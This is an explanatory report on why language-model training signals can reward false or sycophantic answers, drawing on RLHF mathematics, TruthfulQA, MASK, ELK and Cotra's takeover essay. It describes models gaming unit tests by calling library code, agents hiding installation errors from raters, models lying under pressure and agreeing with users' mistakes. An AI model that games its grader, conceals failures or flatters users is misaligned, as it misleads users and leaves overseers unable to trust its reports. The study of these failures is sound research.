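# Training signals and truth: when a model is rewarded for passing rather than for being right

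## What training signals measure, and where they part from truth

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. A training signal determines the direction of each adjustment. It may be a reference text, a person's preference between two answers, a score or a test result. In this report, the grader is the person, model or program that produces the signal.

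These signals all track truth to some extent, since people mostly prefer correct answers and working code mostly passes its tests. But none of them measures truth directly, and any of them can score a false answer above a true one. Researchers disagree about what a model learns when that happens.

### The stages of training

Developers first train a model to predict each token from the tokens before it in a very large body of human text, much of it from the web. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 4.6 if the model gave that token 1% and about 0.7 if it gave it 50%. Each update moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, which makes the human continuation a little more probable whether or not the passage is true.

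This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. The method is still a good one to learn from because its steps are clearly separated. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write the kind of answers it wanted, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The update works as before, except that the text to predict is now a contractor's answer.

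Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which output they would prefer. A reward model assigns each answer a single number. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the predicted probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

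$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even split and a lead of one point means about 73%. InstructGPT then wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, which carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers usually limit how far this can go. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual objective as

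$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers after training, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy, its distribution before this step. In RLHF, the base policy is normally a model already trained on demonstrations rather than a base model. KL measures how much the two distributions differ. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. The larger it is, the further the model moves from what it would have written anyway towards answers the reward model scores highly. Developers can also apply pressure without changing the weights, by drawing many answers from the base policy and keeping the one with the best score.

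Where a program can check the answer, the reward model is unnecessary. This is automatic grading, which the field calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the loop: the model generates several candidate solutions to a question, a verifier returns 1 for each solution that it judges correct and 0 for the others, and the update makes passing solutions likelier and failing ones less likely. In the simplest version, which *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) writes out, each answer contributes

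$$r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

to the update. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ to make this very answer more probable, and the reward $r$ scales the step. With marks of 1 and 0, a failing answer contributes no step and loses probability only because passing answers gain it. The formula has no term for how an answer came to pass.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program used as a grader gives the same mark every time and can't be flattered, but it needs a task with a checkable result, and open-ended helpfulness mostly doesn't have one. For tasks in between, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a second language model judges whether the answer meets each item on a written rubric, and the weighted verdicts add up to the reward. Any mistakes the judge makes also affect the reward.

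The order of these stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published stages of several open models. OLMo 2 was trained first on demonstrations, then with direct preference optimisation (which uses human or machine comparisons without a separate reward model), and last with automatic grading. In Apertus 1.5, reinforcement learning came before the preference stage, and in one version of OLMo 3 it was applied directly to the base model, without demonstrations. Such releases help in studying truth because outsiders can compare a model before and after each signal. *Olmo 3* (2025) makes both the intermediate versions and the training data public, while the most capable commercial models come with nothing comparable.

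Finally, developers choose which version to release. This step involves no gradient, but it still selects for measured performance and determines which behaviour reaches the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considered for ChatGPT releases at the time: test sets for skills such as mathematics and coding, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, and small experiments comparing how users responded to the old and new versions. In April 2025, those experiments favoured an update to the GPT-4o model that some expert testers had found slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because it told users what they wanted to hear.

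### Where the signals depart from truth

A model that predicts people's writing well will give a false statement a high probability if people often write it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such answers imitative falsehoods and distinguishes them from mistakes made because the model hasn't learned its training data well enough, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (the answer is 152,643). A larger model should make fewer of these mistakes but produce more imitative falsehoods, because it fits the data better. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of increasing size what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror, and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

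They wrote 817 questions of this sort, on topics including health, law and conspiracies. The best model they tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. Some of this may reflect how they built the test, since they chose 437 of the questions after discarding candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right.

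The trend with size has since reversed. Ouyang and colleagues already found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, so training after the prediction stage could undo part of the effect. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (January 2025) introduced a revised two-choice version and reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models. It is harder to say how much better they are, because a program can often pick the true answer without seeing the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% this way on the original multiple-choice version. The revision did not fully fix the problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) picked out the true answer 68.9% of the time without the question, using six surface features, chiefly the number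 of negations. *HalluLens* (2025) also warns of reference answers that are wrong or out of date. The surface-feature problem affects the multiple-choice versions, whereas the 58% figure came from full-sentence answers that Lin and colleagues marked by hand. The 2021 finding therefore still holds for the models of that time, but a high multiple-choice score today is fairly weak evidence that a model has stopped repeating misconceptions. Even perfectly true training text would not remove every error if *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is right that some arise from the statistics of the prediction objective itself.

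A reward model trained on human feedback predicts preference rather than truth. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and makes clear that he thinks it does. A rater who shares the misconception will rate the confirming answer higher. A rater who doesn't share it may still do so, because that answer feels more supportive than a correction. Shapira and colleagues discuss both causes, and either can teach the reward model to favour sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when that view is false or unsound. More careful raters would help with the knuckle question, but care only helps where raters are able to check the answer. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) compare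 the extreme case, where raters cannot check, to a hunter-gatherer who has to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

Automatic grading goes wrong when the test is incomplete. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a task in which models had to write custom kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip, and unit tests checked whether the code worked. Some models wrote no kernel and instead called ready-made components from PyTorch, a standard software library. Their outputs were right, so the tests passed. This is reward gaming, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. A passing test stands in for the claim that the program does what the task asked, and in this case the claim was false. Automatic graders can also reject correct answers. For example, a checker that compares text strings may reject "one half" when the answer key has "0.5".

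Shapira and colleagues distinguish between the last two cases in a way that affects the remedy. If a test or a proof checker favours bad answers, someone specified it wrongly, and a better specification would fix it. A reward model is meant to reflect what people prefer, so it can favour agreement even when it works exactly as intended.

### Truthful outputs, honest models, accurate beliefs

It is tempting to say that a model trained on such signals "learns to lie". That runs together several properties that can come apart. Evans and colleagues define them side by side, where $S$ is any statement:

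- truthful: if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true;
- honest: if the system states $S$, then it believes $S$;
- undeluded: if the system believes $S$, then $S$ is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful. Neither condition is enough alone, because an honest system with false beliefs will sincerely state falsehoods, and a system with accurate beliefs can be dishonest. A system that never says anything satisfies the definitions trivially, so Lin and colleagues, who counted "No comment" as truthful, scored informativeness separately.

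Truthfulness is the easiest of the three to check, because you only have to compare the output with the world. To check honesty, you also need some account of what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. They first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to misstate a proposition, then ask about the same proposition neutrally three times. They count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief shown in the neutral answers. Of the 30 models they tested, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accurate beliefs (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60).

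These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Some of the test prompts also ask the model to draft material that could mislead a third party, so a low score partly measures willingness to follow the prompt. The separation between the two quantities is a more durable result than the percentages. Ren and colleagues likewise caution that higher scores on TruthfulQA may come from greater knowledge and need not mean greater honesty. *Safetywashing* (2024) similarly found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

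Training can in principle damage any of the three. Evans and colleagues suggest that if a model is rewarded for a false statement and also penalised for contradicting its own beliefs, it could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Developers could not then detect the problem by checking for honesty, because the model's statements would match its beliefs.

### A user who suggests the wrong answer

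Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that he thinks it's Sydney but isn't really sure. The model can agree, or it can correct him and say Canberra. Shapira and colleagues use prompts like this, which attach a mistaken suggestion to a factual question, because the right answer is known and the suggestion puts visible pressure on the model to give a different one.

The signals treat the two replies differently. Web text includes many pages that give Canberra, but also conversations in which people go along with one another. A demonstration will almost certainly contain the correction if its writer knows the answer or looks it up. A rater comparing the two replies may pick either, while grading against an answer key always rewards Canberra.

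If the trained model says Sydney, we cannot tell why from the reply alone. The model may lack the fact, in which case it would probably also fail when the user does not suggest an answer. It may represent Canberra as correct and say Sydney anyway, which is dishonest in the sense above. Or the training may have changed which answer it represents as correct.

There are three accounts of what training on signals of this kind does. According to the first, training favours whatever scores best, so if the grader tends to prefer "Sydney" in such conversations, training will make "Sydney" more likely. According to the second, truthful habits largely survive imperfect signals, because a model that has given correct answers in many other situations does not lose the habit over a limited number of bad marks. According to the third, models come to pursue the score itself. The model works out what its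 grader would reward, and answers "Canberra" when graded against an answer key and "Sydney" when graded by a rater who likes agreement.

These three claims answer different questions, though people often present them as rivals. The claim about scoring concerns which outputs training favours. The claim about habits concerns how strongly training favours them, given what the model already does. The claim about pursuing the score concerns what the model has learned. Two models that both say "Sydney" today could have learned different things, one a habit of agreeing with users and the other a habit of pleasing whoever grades it. They would give different answers as soon as the grader changed.

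## The view that training favours whatever scores best

On this view, you can predict what training will do to a model from the scores. The prediction doesn't depend on the model's goals or on whether it can detect that somebody is grading it.

Training that favours whatever scores best threatens truthfulness only if false answers sometimes outscore true ones and the difference in score changes the model's behaviour. There are several arguments that false answers will sometimes score higher. The mathematics of the training objective gives an estimate of how much this matters.

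### Where graders are wrong, honesty costs reward

The best-known version of the argument is in Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). Cotra imagines a company that trains a future model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, from programming to business advice, and rewards it largely according to human judgement. The evaluators try to reward truthful answers, but in practice they reward the answers they believe to be true. When they are mistaken and Alex knows better, the honest answer predictably earns less. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by lying about this, or at least by softening it. She would be surprised if the people who choose a modern company's feedback did not also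 mistake some truths for dangerous or immoral lies.

A policy that is always honest scores lower than one that is honest except when it can tell that the evaluators hold a false belief, which it then repeats. The two policies earn the same on every other question. If evaluators are wrong about 2 questions in 100 and give one point for every answer they think correct, the honest policy averages 0.98 and the other averages 1.00. The gap is small, but updates come from individual answers, and on those two questions the honest answer scores 0 while the false one scores 1.

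Cotra considers the standard ways to improve grading, including more thoughtful evaluators, a requirement that the model justify its choices, penalties for lying in artificial situations designed to tempt it, and corrections to rewards that evaluators gave by mistake. She expects these measures to remove most of the bad behaviour that evaluators can detect. They also change which falsehoods earn reward. Honesty can earn as much reward as dishonesty only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more. Even then it earns no more than dishonesty, because training does not reward honesty itself.

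This ranking is hard to dispute once you grant that evaluators err in ways that a model can predict. It is less clear that training will find the top-ranked policy. Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially simple or natural strategy, so training might settle on it despite a slightly lower reward. She replies that it would be dangerous to count on training being powerful enough to produce a transformative model, yet too weak to find a strategy that consistently scores better. This is a judgement about how training behaves, which she doesn't support with a calculation. Her scenario also assumes that the company takes only basic precautions and that Alex understands its own training in detail. A model without that understanding could still drift towards saying what evaluators believe, because those answers scored well, but it couldn't look for new ways to raise its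 score.

### Two reporters with the same score

Even if graders never made a mistake, training might not favour truthful answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show why with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault by searching through possible sequences of actions. A trained predictor forecasts what the camera will show for each sequence, and the system carries out the one whose forecast looks best by human standards. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

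Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by training a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can only label cases they understand, so the plan is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it will also answer the hard ones honestly.

At least two quite different reporters would do perfectly on the easy cases. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The predictor might track what is at every point in space, for instance, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports which description fits. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude,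 and reports that conclusion. The two differ only where people go wrong:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is gone and the labeller can see this | "Gone" | "Gone" | Neither |
| The diamond is gone but the labeller marks it as safe | "Gone" | "Safe" | Human simulator |
| The diamond is gone, nobody could detect it, and nobody labels the case | "Gone" | "Safe" | Neither |

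The middle row is Cotra's argument again in a simpler setting. If people label 10,000 cases and get 1% of them wrong, the direct translator loses marks on 100 cases and the human simulator on none. This assumes the mistakes follow from what the labellers saw and believed. If a labeller's finger slips, both reporters lose a mark, because neither can predict it.

If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters score exactly the same, and the outcome depends on something else, such as which one is simpler. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that the direct translator, which is the honest reporter, would win, because the predictor already represents what is going on. But they also describe a world in which it would not, where the predictor models everything as a grid of tiny cells and each object that people recognise corresponds to an enormous pattern of cells.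 The direct translator has to store the whole pattern for each object, while the human simulator needs only the rules by which people expect objects to behave. These rules grow much more slowly than the patterns do, so with large enough objects the direct translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator.

Attempts to break the tie by adding something to the score have had similar problems. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward without becoming honest. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers, pick one of the situations a person would consider compatible with the video, and answer as if that situation were real.

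These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can think of any coherent world in which it fails, however unlikely that world is. Their report therefore does not establish that real models become human simulators, but it does show that a perfect score on checked cases is no evidence of which reporter you have. The scoring view also cannot predict which of two policies training will favour when both score the same.

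### Raters who see only part of what happened

Evaluators can be wrong even if they hold no false beliefs about the world in general, because they often don't see everything a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that installs software packages by typing commands, while the rater reads only a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction to discard error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

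Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and an untouched system at 0. If she thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability $q$, she values a silent log at $-6q$. This is better than −5 when $q$ is below 5/6, so the agent gets a higher rating by hiding a failure unless she is very suspicious. Her extra dislike of concealment does little to prevent it, because she can't see when it occurs. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this task, the agent switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where their theory predicted.

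They also prove a general result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average value, by the rater's own standards, of what really happens under policy $\pi$, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be the average value that the rater would estimate from what she sees. Standard RLHF treats her comparisons as if she had seen everything, so it ends up maximising $J_{\text{obs}}$. Her errors have two parts. $E^+(\pi)$ is the average amount by which she overestimates, counting zero when she doesn't, and $E^-(\pi)$ is the average amount by which she underestimates. It follows that

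$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose a policy that looks best to the rater is not really best, and a policy that really is best does not look best to her. The best-looking policy then has the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the lower $J$, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so $E^+$ is higher, $E^-$ is lower, or both. When $E^+$ is higher, the rater overestimates more and the policy looks better to her, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. When $E^-$ is lower, she underestimates less but the policy does worse by her real standards, which they call *overjustification*. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and it also covers direct preference optimisation.

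In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of Lang's co-authors, illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, see him working. A software agent does the same when it prints pages of messages that the rater would prefer not to read, to prove that an installation succeeded.

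Emmons stresses that the definition of deceptive inflation requires no reasoning about the rater, so an agent that learns by trial and error that silent logs score well satisfies it. The result therefore fits the scoring view well, but "deceptive" has a weaker meaning here than usual. As Filan points out, a policy could count as deceptive merely because it informs the rater less well than the ideal policy would.

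Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could fix the problem by giving the training algorithm information about what raters can see. In four toy cases with simulated raters, ordinary RLHF always missed the best policy. The adjusted version found it in three, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the remaining case, even unlimited comparisons would not have been enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from the comparisons which of the two the rater would prefer. The adjustment also requires knowing what each rater would believe on seeing each log, which developers could at best estimate.

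### From a score advantage to a change in behaviour

All of this concerns which policy would score higher. To know how far training moves a model towards that policy, you need to go back to the RLHF objective, expected reward minus $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$. Shapira and colleagues start from the policy that maximises it:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right]$$

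In words, you multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then divide by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one again. To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective then equals

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second can never be positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi_\beta$.

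Now let $g$ be any measurable feature of an answer, such as whether it agrees with a user's mistake. Its average after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting its average under the base policy leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\beta r}$ among the answers the model was already giving. Price's equation, which describes change under natural selection, has the same form. Truth affects this only through its effect on $r$, so the formula also implies that training will make a model more truthful wherever the grader reliably prefers true answers.

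For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with probability $p$ under the base policy, the change becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers that show the behaviour and $m_0$ is its average over the others. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the base policy is split evenly and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy which is confident in its answer, whatever the user suggests, will hardly become more sycophantic.

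Suppose the user has suggested Sydney, 20% of the base policy's answers agree with him, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer 1 and every correction 0. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by $e^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ they become about 0.68, which means that 40% of answers agree. At $\beta = 3$ they are about 5 to 1, and 83% agree. The same calculation for rarer behaviour gives:

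| Agreement under the base policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 52% |

The same grader bias can therefore leave one model almost untouched and change another completely. This is the main qualification the mathematics adds to the slogan that training favours whatever scores best. The bottom row also shows that a low starting rate protects a model only up to a point. A model that agrees once in a thousand answers is safe at moderate pressure, but in the ideal case enough pressure overcomes any starting point except zero. The pressure needed depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless you know how far apart the scores are.

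Selecting among finished answers has a similar effect. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction and you keep the best of $N$ answers, a correction is selected only when all $N$ answers are corrections. If 20% of answers agree, the selected answer agrees with probability $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 59% for $N = 4$ and 97% for $N = 16$. If 0.1% agree, the probability for $N = 16$ is 1.6%.

The general formula for best-of-$N$ replaces $e^{\beta r}$ with a power of the answer's rank, so the two methods respond differently to small advantages. If agreement scored only 0.01 higher than correction, training at $\beta = 3$ would raise it from 20% to about 20.5%. Best-of-16 would still raise it to 97%, because the size of the lead doesn't affect the ranking. Real scores for agreeing and correcting answers overlap, so selection would be less consistent than this.

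### How raters' preferences become a reward gap

The one-point gap in the example corresponds to a specific pattern in raters' choices. The relevant comparisons are mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correction, because comparing two agreeing answers reveals little about the effect of agreement. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each mixed pair and average them. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the gap between the mean rewards of agreeing answers and corrections.

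A gap of one point therefore means that raters choose agreement in about 73% of mixed pairs. A much weaker preference can still have a large effect. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the gap is only 0.2, but agreement rises from 20% to 31% at $\beta = 3$ and to 65% at $\beta = 10$. The 65% rate is higher than the 55% rate at which raters chose agreement.

Agreement doesn't always gain when raters choose it more often than not. Suppose all corrections are equally good. Nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is such crude flattery that it loses 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (about −0.09), because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine.

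With extremely weak optimisation, agreement would fall a little. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap determines the direction of change only in this weak regime. With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers in each group matter most. In the flattery example, the direction reverses at a $\beta$ of about 0.1, and agreement rises from 20% to about 25% at $\beta = 1$, because training removes the crude flattery and keeps the agreeing answers that raters liked. A developer who inspected average rewards would have expected agreement to fall.

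The result also holds with some error in the reward model. Suppose the real and predicted preference rates for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. Agreement is then certain to have the higher mean reward if the average log-odds of raters choosing it exceed about 0.22, which corresponds to a rate of around 56%.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the way companies collect ratings affects the size of the bias. If the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as when chatbot users rate the replies they receive, the rater always shares the misconception in the question, while an independent rater often won't. On the public reward models they measured, agreement had the higher mean score for roughly 30–40% of prompts, so for most prompts the same mechanism would favour correction.

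They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty of

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

from agreeing answers, whenever this is positive and the user's belief is false. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, the penalty is exactly 1. It returns agreement to 20%, but no lower. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect that an answer endorses a false belief, and Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against an imperfect detector may teach the model to exploit its errors. It also requires somebody to know which beliefs are false, so it can't help with the questions in Cotra's argument, where the evaluators themselves are wrong.

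### What the theorems assume and leave open

The formula for $\pi_\beta$ describes an ideal end point, since Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and an optimiser that reaches the exact maximum. Actual training uses a limited number of sampled answers, which matters most for rare behaviour. If a model agrees with a false suggestion once in a thousand answers, and the algorithm samples eight answers to a prompt, more than 99% of such batches contain no agreeing answer. The update can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never gave. A real model may therefore stay well below the 52% in the bottom row of the table, particularly if training is short.

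The theorems also concern only the distribution of outputs, so they can't show what a model has learned when it says "Sydney" more often. Cotra expects a model as capable as Alex to work out what its raters would like, but that conclusion depends on her assumptions about Alex's abilities, and the covariance formula adds no support for it.

The most important simplification is that the mathematics treats every prompt separately, as if training could set the answer to one question without affecting any other. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding agreement about a user's poem might also make the model more likely to agree with users about capital cities, even if raters always preferred the right capital. A large number of well-graded factual questions could also keep the model accurate on the few where its graders are wrong. The formula has no term linking one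 prompt to another, so it cannot be used to predict which effect is stronger.

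## The view that truthful habits survive imperfect signals

People who expect truthful habits to survive point to two features of training that the formula for $\pi_\beta$ omits: training samples a limited number of answers, and the model uses the same weights for every question. They accept that graders sometimes prefer a false answer. But they doubt that training will sample most of those answers, or that a model which has told the truth on thousands of other questions will learn to answer the badly graded ones falsely.

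### Reward strengthens what led to it

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the computations that led to the act more likely to run again in similar situations. Those computations were probably about things like recognising rubbish and picking it up, and few, if any, were about the button. Training therefore produces a robot that is good at putting rubbish away, and Turner sees no particular reason why it should come to want button presses.

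Turner answers the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that cares about tidiness scores as well as one that cares about the button.

Turner's argument is about reward-seeking, but it also applies to truthfulness. When a model recalls that the capital of Australia is Canberra, says so and gets a reward, the update strengthens the habit of recalling a fact and reporting it. If graders are right about 98 questions in 100, nearly all the reward strengthens this habit. On the other two questions, though, the graders would reward a false answer, so the reply about things that always accompany reward no longer works. The view then has to rely on the model never trying the false answer.

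In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly from the rewards for what it did. Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models uses these methods, so the mechanism is relevant. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. This is a serious gap, because such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what teachers, examiners and customers like to hear. Reward could therefore strengthen computations about the grader from the beginning.

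### A false answer that training never finds

Some learning algorithms are proven to find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner gives the example of value iteration, which keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and passes each situation's value back to the situations that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent using the table would eventually cross the world to take it. But the proof holds only if the algorithm covers every situation, and a real agent gets no reward from a drug it never tries.

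The same thing can happen with a false answer. Suppose an answer key lists Darwin as the capital of Australia by mistake, and the model says "Darwin" once in 100,000 answers. The question comes up ten times in training, and the algorithm samples eight answers each time. If an answer has probability $s$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

which is 0.08% here. Almost certainly, all 80 answers get a mark of 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Eight equal marks cancel out, so the question gives the model no push in any direction. The ideal formula gives a very different result. At $\beta = 12$ it multiplies the odds of "Darwin" by about 163,000 and makes it the answer 62% of the time.

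Suppose the key lists Sydney instead, and the model already says "Sydney" 5% of the time. There is a 34% chance that the first group of eight answers includes "Sydney", and a 98% chance that it appears within 80 answers. Once it appears, the update makes the model more likely to say it again.

Limited exploration therefore protects a model much better against odd falsehoods than against common ones. A model would rarely produce an elaborate deception designed around one grader's blind spots by chance. But raters are most likely to reward common misconceptions and false agreement with the user, which is a problem for the view.

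Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured how much training with automatic grading extends what models can solve. They tested models before and after training on the same questions, with up to thousands of attempts at each. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, questions that only the trained model solved made up at most 2% of its successes. Training mostly made models more reliable on questions they could already solve. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

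The 2% figure is low partly because the original models could already solve most of the questions given enough attempts. For a smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, the figure was 10%. Wu and colleagues counted correct solutions, but the same sampling limit should apply to high-scoring falsehoods. Their results also show that models can lose good answers during training. One trained model solved 48 questions that its predecessor missed, but missed 175 that its predecessor had solved.

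Longer exploration would weaken the protection. A language model ordinarily gives every possible answer some probability, however small, and a million samples would almost certainly include "Darwin". Developers also have good reason to widen exploration, because it can help models discover new solutions. *EEPO* (2025) describes a method that makes the model temporarily unlearn the answers it has just given, so that its next attempts differ. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) describes another, which stops training from eliminating rare but plausible tokens and sustained exploration for around 3,000 steps. Either method could help a model find a new way to fool its grader as easily as it could help it find a new proof.

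### What the model brings from pretraining

Training can find a falsehood that scores well, but by then the model already knows a great deal, and its pretraining data include many writers who try to be accurate. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that reliable sources share enough, in style and in the facts they agree on, for a model to learn a "truthful persona" that it can apply to any topic.

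In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The facts in the training answers were no help with the test questions, yet the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, as marked by a second model. Training on ordinary trivia did not help. A quarter of the training questions worked as well as all of them, which suggests that training brought out a habit the model already had.

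A model could also learn a habit of answering falsely. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on false answers, truthfulness fell to 10%. On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false ones lowered it to 31%. Part of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from surface patterns in the questions, since "no" is often the right answer.

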